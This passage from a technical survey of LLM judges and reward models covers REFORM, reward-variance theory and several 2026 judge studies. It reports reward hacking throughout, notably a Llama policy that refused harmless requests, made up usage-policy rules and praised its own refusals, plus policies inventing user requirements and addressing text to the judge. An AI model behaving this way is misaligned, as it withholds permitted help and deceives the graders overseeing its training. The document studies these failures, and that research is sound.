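To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the preferred responses. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and favours the one that the reward model scores lowest. A second term in the selection formula is meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on swapped preferences and favours the tokens that the reward model scores highest. In one example, a misspelt explanation of how to steal personal data scored 6.0, while the preferred response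 in the original pair scored 3.4.

The researchers ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the misjudged responses with corrected preferences, which increased the training data by about 10%, and retrained the reward model from scratch. The new model was more robust on average when test responses contained padding, repeated phrases or misspelt harmful words, but slightly less robust to capitalised ones.

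Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Retraining from scratch was important, because fine-tuning the existing model on only the new examples cut accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing. Gemini rated policies trained with the new reward model as slightly less harmful.

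REFORM doesn't have a person check each new label. It assumes that a policy trained on preferred responses still writes good ones when the search pushes it towards unusual wording. If such a response is bad, the reward model's low score was right, and the correction makes the reward model worse. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human judgments of the new examples to reduce this risk.

### What happens when the preferences are biased

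Rubric-ARM, Rubric-ARROW, C2 and REFORM treat recorded preferences as correct, so consistent mistakes in these preferences can teach the judge the wrong standard. Suppose the labels favour the better response in 80 of 100 pairs and a longer but worse response in the other 20. A judge that always picks the better response is rewarded on 80 pairs, while one that also learns when the labels favour length can be rewarded on all 100. If the 20 mistakes were random, the judge would have no pattern to learn.

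Training the generator as well can make such a bias harder to notice, because the bias then appears in the rubric as a reasonable requirement. The generator gets a higher reward for a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" if it leads the judge to choose the longer response. In C2, a rubric that correctly requires a short answer would count as misleading on a pair affected by this bias, so the judge would learn to reject it.

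Some of these preferences come from a language model rather than from people. A language model labelled UltraFeedback, which supplied C2's training pairs and part of the data that Rubric-ARM's models first imitated. A judge trained on these labels may learn that model's preferences, and agreeing with them would count as accuracy on a benchmark with similar labels. The gains on IFEval are harder to explain this way, although IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check.

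Kimi K2's answer keys don't depend on anyone's taste, but the judge's first training did, and the keys can't correct preferences unrelated to whether an answer is right. The keys can also contain errors. If a program's tests accept code that works only for the tested inputs, the judge will learn to favour such code.

Human labels can have more serious errors than a bias towards longer responses. In one of REFORM's examples, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a major financial institution, and the response labelled as preferred recommends malware and denial-of-service attacks.

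## Princeton's test of whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. A judge can rank every response correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Their experiments used learned reward models, but their proofs apply to any source of reward, including a judge with a rubric. The result is relevant to Rubric-ARM, C2 and REFORM, which were designed to make judges and reward models more accurate in the expectation that this would train a better policy.

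### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy here is pairwise accuracy, with the order of a reward $r$'s scores checked against a true reward $r_G$ instead of people's preferences. For a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]$$

where $D$ is the source of the pairs. If the policy in training wrote the responses, this is on-policy accuracy. If they come from a fixed benchmark, it is off-policy accuracy. Most published tests of judges measure the second, although a judge in training grades only the policy's own responses.

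Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy $\pi$ is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and variance only on the gaps between them, so a reward can have a lot of one and little of the other. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward that penalises rudeness has no variance for a policy that is always polite.

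### Why a flat reward slows learning

The first theorem concerns $t_\gamma$, the training time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. It gives a minimum for this time:

$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the expectation is an average over the training prompts. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. Because of the cube root, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

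The reason is visible in the gradient that training follows:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

If every likely response scores close to the average, the first factor is nearly zero for all of them, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A rare response with a very different score also contributes little, because the policy hardly ever generates it. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, so the harder part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too.

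The theorem gives only a minimum training time. For long responses, this minimum may be far below the actual time, because the constant $C$ shrinks with the square of the maximum response length. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast learning.

### A perfect reward that teaches arbitrarily slowly

For the other two theorems, Razin and colleagues assume a simpler "tabular" policy, which stores a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The second theorem compares two rewards. For any starting policy and any number $T\ge1$, there is a perfectly accurate reward with

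$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ 2\,|S|\,\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\,T$$

where $|S|$ is the number of training prompts. $T$ can be as large as one likes, so there is no limit to how slowly a perfect ranking can teach. There is also a reward that orders at most a share $2/|Y|$ of the pairs correctly, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible responses, but needs a time of only about $1/\pi_0(y^*)$. Here $y^*$ is a response whose true reward exceeds the policy's average by more than $\gamma$.

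The slow reward puts every response in the right order but leaves only tiny gaps between the likely ones. The fast reward gives $y^*$ a far higher score than anything else and orders all the other responses wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, the fast reward orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. It works because its top score goes to a good response, which fits the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest scores do the most damage. If the top score went to a bad response, the policy would learn bad behaviour just as quickly.

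Even a "fast" training time is impractically long if it is proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, because a response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-150}$. Real networks avoid this because learning from one response also changes the probability of similar ones, which doesn't happen with a tabular policy.

According to the third theorem, the best reward depends on the policy. For example, one reward might give +1 to an excellent response A and −1 to everything else, while a second does the same for another excellent response, B. If a policy writes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.0001, the first reward has a variance of $4\times0.1\times0.9=0.36$ and the second only about 0.0004. The policy therefore learns quickly from the first reward and hardly at all from the second. A policy with the two probabilities swapped would learn quickly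 from the second reward instead, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

All three proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few responses per prompt, which adds noise. The conclusions also don't extend to best-of-$n$ sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal because only the ranking matters.

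### The experiment with a perfect but flat reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every response. Like Gao and colleagues, they defined it by a strong reward model's scores. They used ArmoRM as that reward model and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy.

The Princeton researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixes of training pairs. The share of pairs generated by the policy itself ranged from 100% to 0%, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. For a sixth reward, they divided ArmoRM's own scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of responses to each prompt perfect, but in that half, responses to the same prompt received almost equal scores.

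| Reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, half of the prompts flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled every reward so that its scores on a sample of 5,000 responses to 500 prompts had a standard deviation of 1. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a reward's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help a policy choose between two answers to the same question.

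The researchers trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The perfectly accurate but flat reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

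After one epoch, which covered half of the prompts, the true improvement correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of pairs, had the strongest correlation, at 0.940. The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and then varied that version in three ways.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
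|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as the truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The correlation of 0.834 is the highest of five results, and in the last row accuracy predicted improvement better than variance did. Each correlation also appears to be based on only six rewards. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.834, and from −0.89 to 0.69 for one of −0.283. The combined measure predicted improvement most consistently, which supports the milder claim that a reward needs both accuracy and variance.

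The five learned reward models in the main experiment rank in exactly the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which property mattered. The evidence that variance matters by itself comes from the flattened reward and from ArmoRM. The flattened reward is a special case because the policy learned almost nothing from half of the prompts and learned normally from the rest. Its slow progress is partly what one would expect from halving the training data. Flattening all the prompts equally would not have worked as a test, since the rescaling would have undone it. Changing the share of flattened prompts or the factor of 1,000 did not alter the trends much.

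### When accuracy matters more

Accuracy became more important as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy trained on the true reward itself, and in some cases it fell. The accurate rewards also produced more improvement for a given KL divergence from the starting policy. At the same true reward, a policy trained on the perfect but flat reward had diverged much less than one trained on a less accurate reward model. If a developer can train for a long time or wants the policy to stay close to the original, accuracy therefore matters more than the results after one epoch suggest.

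It also matters which responses are used to measure accuracy. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Across the experiments, reward models with this combination worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, so a developer choosing by a benchmark of other models' responses would have picked the wrong one.

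Razin and colleagues tested the third theorem with four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it never gave the largest true gain. For policies of about 1 billion parameters, the reward model that gave the largest true gain was different for each policy: GRM-Gemma-2-2B for Pythia (by a negligible margin), RM-Tulu-V2-8B for Llama, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

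However, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the highest average gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though its lead on the instruction-following model was within the noise. It also had the best score of the four on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, so choosing by the benchmark would have worked for these larger policies.

### What GRPO does to a flat judge

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt. Judge A scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and judge B scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both judges rank the responses in the same order, but the variance of A's scores is 0.085 and the variance of B's is 0.000125, 680 times smaller. If these were the policy's only responses and equally likely, the minimum training time in the first theorem would be about nine times as long with B.

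The theorem doesn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the picture.

| Response | A's score | Minus the mean | GRPO advantage | B's score | Minus the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.40 | −1.37 | 0.49 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 1.34 |

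If training only subtracts the mean, the best response's advantage is 27 times as large under judge A as under judge B. After the division, the two judges give nearly the same advantages, so B's compressed scores no longer slow training.

B still has two problems. The first is ties, which are common with rubric rewards. If B reported scores to one decimal place, all four responses would get 0.5 and every advantage would be zero. The second is noise. If each judge's scores varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, A would almost never reverse the order of two responses, but B would swap two neighbouring responses 36% of the time and rank the worst above the best 14% of the time. About 70% of the variance in B's scores would be noise, and the division would magnify it to the same size as A's real differences.

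Multiplying B's scores by a constant doesn't help, because it also multiplies the noise. Razin and colleagues make the same point about gradient estimates, and in their early experiments rescaling the rewards did not change the results. The remedy is a judge or rubric whose scores vary more between responses than across repeated scorings of the same response.

The Princeton researchers ran GRPO with the four public reward models, but not with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward. With Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest true improvement, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the other three. With Llama-3.2-1B, the four results were too close to rank. Variance therefore did not predict which reward model would train the best policy here, though the four also differ in accuracy. The lowest-variance model had also narrowly led with RLOO.

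These runs could hardly have shown a penalty for flatness, because the researchers sampled only two responses per prompt. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the gap between the rewards. Apart from ties and the small constant in the denominator, a flattened reward would have had the same effect on the policy as the true reward. The theory applies more directly to methods that skip the division, such as the Dr. GRPO variant that Shen and colleagues used to train with refined rubrics.

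### A small judge that trained the best policy

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between judge accuracy and training results that resembles Princeton's. They wanted a cheaper judge, so they read the verdict from a language model's internal activations instead of having the model write it. They gave a frozen model a prompt, a response and one criterion, then trained a linear classifier, which they call a probe, on the activations to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met.

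The Princeton researchers tested probes on four sizes of Qwen3, using science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using each probe as the reward. GPT-4o graded the resulting policies on 100 new prompts. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Policy's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490 to 0.631) |
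| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573 to 0.708) |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514 to 0.659) |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432 to 0.575) |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662) |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate one trained the second best. The gap of 0.137 between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is probably too large to be due to the choice of the 100 test prompts, but the gap between the 1.7B and 4B probes could easily be. Each judge had only one training run, so even the larger gap may partly reflect chance differences in training.

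Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly every rollout a very high score, which left GRPO with little variation to learn from. In eight groups of four responses from step 800, the checkpoint they evaluated, the 8B probe's scores were nearly constant within every group, while the 1.7B probe's varied more.

This fits the theory of reward variance, but it also fits reward hacking. By step 800, the policy had been trained throughout to satisfy the 8B probe. If the probe gave the policy's responses nearly full marks while GPT-4o gave them about half, the policy may have found responses that the probe wrongly credits. The flat scores would then be a result of training rather than the cause of the poor policy. Scores from the start of training, together with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same rollouts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

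The researchers also measured accuracy under different conditions from training, using reference answers and responses from one version of Qwen3-4B. When they added responses from two other models, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. For training, they used a separate probe fitted on 500 responses instead of 2,400. Nobody measured how accurate the larger probes were on the policy's own responses, so the 8B probe may have been the less accurate judge of those responses.

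Training with the 1.7B probe improved the policy on measures besides GPT-4o's judgments. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's response in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained policy's in 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has known answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The probe also took less than a tenth as long to judge responses as the 8B model, which wrote out its verdicts.

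### Changing the judge while keeping precise criteria

Judge size made no clear difference in an experiment at Amazon. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the judge that supplied the reward, keeping the rubrics the same. Their method rewrites the training prompts so that a rubric can distinguish between the responses.

One original prompt asks, in broken English, what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite asks for the upper limit in a 2018 guideline, and all four sampled responses fail all six criteria of its rubric. The method's rewrite instead describes a powerlifter with a measured level of 1,450 ng/dL and asks a sports medicine consultant what to do. Ten of the 13 criteria for that prompt, such as ruling out natural causes, separate the four responses. In Princeton's terms, the simple rewrite's rubric has no reward variance for this policy, however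 accurate the judge is.

The method also keeps only prompts on which the policy initially meets 20% to 50% of the rubric. Without this filter, the score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, fell from 76.5 to 69.7. The scores in the judge experiment are lower than these two because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the final policies.

| Training judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (Chinese legal tasks) |
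|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The model improved with all three judges, and no judge was clearly best. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the final test, but this gave it no visible advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to apply a given rubric matters more than its general ability. Most of their criteria, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, state the content to look for, which makes them easier to apply.

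The experiment tests judge size more than accuracy. On 100 verdicts checked by people, Qwen3-235B agreed with them in 83% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 81%, a difference too small to expect much effect on training. The researchers did not check Qwen3-32B in this way. The two larger judges mostly erred in opposite directions. Qwen3-235B gave 16 false credits and 1 false rejection, while Sonnet 4.6 gave 1 false credit and 18 false rejections. The policy trained with Qwen3-235B was no worse, although false credits should do more harm in training. The standard training run lasted only 60 steps, which may be too few for a policy to exploit the false credits. Scale AI studied this risk with weak and strong judges.

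### A better-calibrated judge with no clear gain

Calibration is a third property of a judge, alongside accuracy and variance. If a calibrated judge gives many responses a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% of them are. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a better-calibrated judge trains a better policy. They work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they used.

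The judge reads a maths problem and a response and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. It sees no answer key and writes no reasoning, unlike some of the judges that researchers at Meta and Yale compared. The control judge was built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and used the same prompt, but took its probability from the model's next word. The Princeton researchers adjusted both judges' probabilities using the same 1,024 labelled responses from other models.

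<br>

The researchers trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy for 100 steps with Dr. GRPO, so the size of the gaps between scores directly affected the updates. They measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems with known answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

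On the policy's own responses, the calibrated judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. When only one of eight responses was correct, the calibrated judge also gave it the highest score more often, 59.3% of the time compared with 52.3%. But the policy trained with the calibrated judge scored only 1.30 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 3.10, and Agnihotri and Kapoor do not claim that it was the better policy.

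The test had little room to show a difference. Even training with the answer key beat training with the ordinary judge by only 1.4 points, less than the margin of error of about 1.8 points. In 57% of the groups, the policy's eight responses were all correct or all wrong, so a judge that was better at ranking correct responses above wrong ones could not help there. Part of the calibration advantage also disappears in training. The ordinary judge's scores were too low on average, but subtracting each group's mean score removes any error that all its responses share.

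A further experiment came close to testing reward variance directly. It used 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, where all eight responses often scored 0 against the answer key and the policy learned nothing from them. The researchers added partial credit of up to half a point, based on their judge's estimate of how far a failed solution got before its first error. Correct answers still scored 1, so they all still ranked above the wrong ones. Between 42% and 51% of the groups had no correct answer and now received graded scores instead of zeros. After 50 steps, the policy scored 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone. With a single run of each kind, the difference was 0.4 points (interval −1.3 to 2.1), so the added variance had no clear effect on accuracy.

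## The Meta and Yale test of judges that reason before scoring

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judges scored each response without writing any reasoning. Reasoning judges do better on benchmarks of response pairs, but reasoning makes a judge slower and uses more compute, because the judge may write hundreds of tokens about every rollout. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale University found that reasoning judges also train better policies, as measured by another language model. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that a policy with top scores was refusing harmless requests.

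### Training small judges to imitate a large one

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a strong model's scores as the standard for quality. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned at length and then scored each response from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score at once. The reasoning judges first learned by distillation, which here means imitating the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's:

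$$r=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the small judge's score, $s$ is the reference judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score three points off earns 0.89, and an output without a valid score earns −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of unusable judge outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The reward was the judge's expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $x$. If the judge assigns equal probability to 7 and 8, for example, the reward is 7.5. Using the expected score makes ties rarer and preserves some reward variance. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge. During training, both the training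 judge and the reference judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

In a preliminary trial, policies started writing text aimed at the judge. So the researchers marked where each response began and ended, and told the judges to treat any response crafted to earn a high score as very poor.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached a score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and usually allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

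Policies trained with the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges also scored close to 9 with the training judge, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising too. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A distilled 1.7B judge was too weak to have this effect. Reference scores for policies trained with it fell, though less severely than for those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

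Each judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict these results. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on 738 test examples.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
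| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.88 | Mostly fell |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 85.99 | Better, but uneven |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. The distilled 4B judge's agreement was almost four points lower, yet policies trained with it kept improving according to the reference judge. Three judges with agreement of about 86 produced three different outcomes. One reason for this mismatch may be that the test measures agreement off-policy, on responses from other models.

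Liu and colleagues also gave the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B, which it read before giving one overall score. Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but raised the trained judge's agreement by only 1.9 points and did not stop the policies from exploiting the trained judge. The study tested only this implicit aggregation. A judge that gives a separate verdict on each criterion might be harder to exploit.

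Reasoning wasn't sufficient either. When the researchers taught the judges to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, policies exploited them much as they had the non-reasoning judges. The short, medium and long versions of the distilled 8B judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per response, and the reference judge gave higher scores to policies trained with the versions that reasoned longer.

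### A policy that refused and praised its refusals

The researchers then read the policies' responses. The Llama policy trained with the distilled 4B judge had stopped doing what users asked. It claimed that a request broke a usage policy, made up a rule against it, and added an assessment that the refusal was correct. It did this even when the user asked for an essay about good habits. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 responses they inspected.

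The reference judge scored these refusals highly. Liu and colleagues changed the wording and structure of the judge's prompt several times and added rules against this specific pattern, but the judge still didn't detect it. A developer who adds a criterion against a known exploit therefore can't assume that the judge will apply it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

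In a second experiment, the researchers trained the Llama model with an 8B reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of comparisons it won. With eight rollouts per prompt, there are 28 pairs to compare instead of eight responses to score, and training took about six times as long. The policy did well on both parts, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 often treated these as the user's own requirements, which counted against the other response.

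### What one judge can show about another

Given these results, the rising curves don't show that the responses became more useful. The experiment defines quality as whatever the reference judge scores highly, so the policies trained with distilled judges succeeded by that definition even though their responses were useless to someone who wanted an essay. The gap between the two judges' scores nearly closed because both judges scored these responses highly.

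Distillation may have made this more likely. A small judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning can also learn its mistakes, so that the same exploit works on both. The results for judges trained without distillation fit this explanation, since the exploits that worked on them earned low scores from the reference judge. But copied mistakes can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training and also accepted the refusals. Some weaknesses therefore seem to be common to many language models.

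The non-reasoning judges' failure was easier to catch because the reference score fell, so a developer watching it would have known to stop training near the peak. With the distilled judges, that developer would have seen both scores rising and continued training.

A second judge is therefore a weaker check than it appears, even if it has a different prompt and was made by a different process. Simpler checks would have caught this exploit, such as counting refusals on harmless prompts, which would have risen sharply, or having a person read a few dozen responses. The sudden jump in the reference score after hundreds of steps of slow improvement was also a reason to investigate. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and prompts, updating the rubrics, and training judges on adversarial responses. Both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, so newer judges might also recognise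 the pattern.

The experiment does not show how much the policies improved before they found the exploit, because all the reported scores come from language models. Part of the slow early rise in scores may have been a real gain in quality.

### The judge's capability and its lead over the policy

Problems with known answers avoid this uncertainty because a program can measure the true result. They also make it possible to test what determines how quickly a policy exploits a judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Its experiments trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker Flash Lite judge, and the policy hacked the reward faster when the judge was weakened further. But weakening the judge reduces its absolute ability and also puts it further behind the policy, so this result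 doesn't show which of the two matters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Wang trained them in 12 combinations of policy and judge, using eight judges from several model families. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no answer key. Without reasoning first, it gave its probability that the final answer was correct.

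Wang measured hacking by the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The threshold for acceptance stayed at the level where the judge had accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If the false positive rate rises from $FPR_0$ to $FPR$, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{FPR-FPR_0}{1-FPR_0}$$

For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, so $h$ is about 0.81. The judge's capability is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its lead over the policy is

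$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{AUC})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the lead sets the pace, a policy should need at least as long to exploit a judge that is further ahead of it. Wang chose two pairs of combinations in advance to test this.

| Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | $h$ in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
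| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge that failed sooner had the larger lead but the lower AUC. The first pair's ratio of 3.5 is somewhat inflated because the 7B judge levelled off just below 0.5 and so reached that threshold late. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio is 2.6.

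Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC ended with a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled fraction's correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. A judge's size didn't reliably predict its resistance to being fooled. With the same 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

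No combination of judge and policy raised average accuracy on new mathematics problems by more than four points at any stage of training. With the 3B judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% by step 150, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training with the answer key instead of a judge raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with the answer key, which may be due to chance.

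The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was right until the last addition, which gave 31 instead of 41. This helps explain why AUC was informative, since it measures whether a judge can tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one. It may be less informative for stranger responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first trained policies on examples that included meaningless responses that some judges accept, which made up about a quarter of the total. They found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policies would exploit it. A better predictor was how often the starting policy produced a given kind of response, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

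Wang's study doesn't refute the claim about judges weaker than the policy. Only one of its judges was smaller than the policy it graded, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy. All the models were small, and none of the judges reasoned before scoring.

### Policies that reason about the grader

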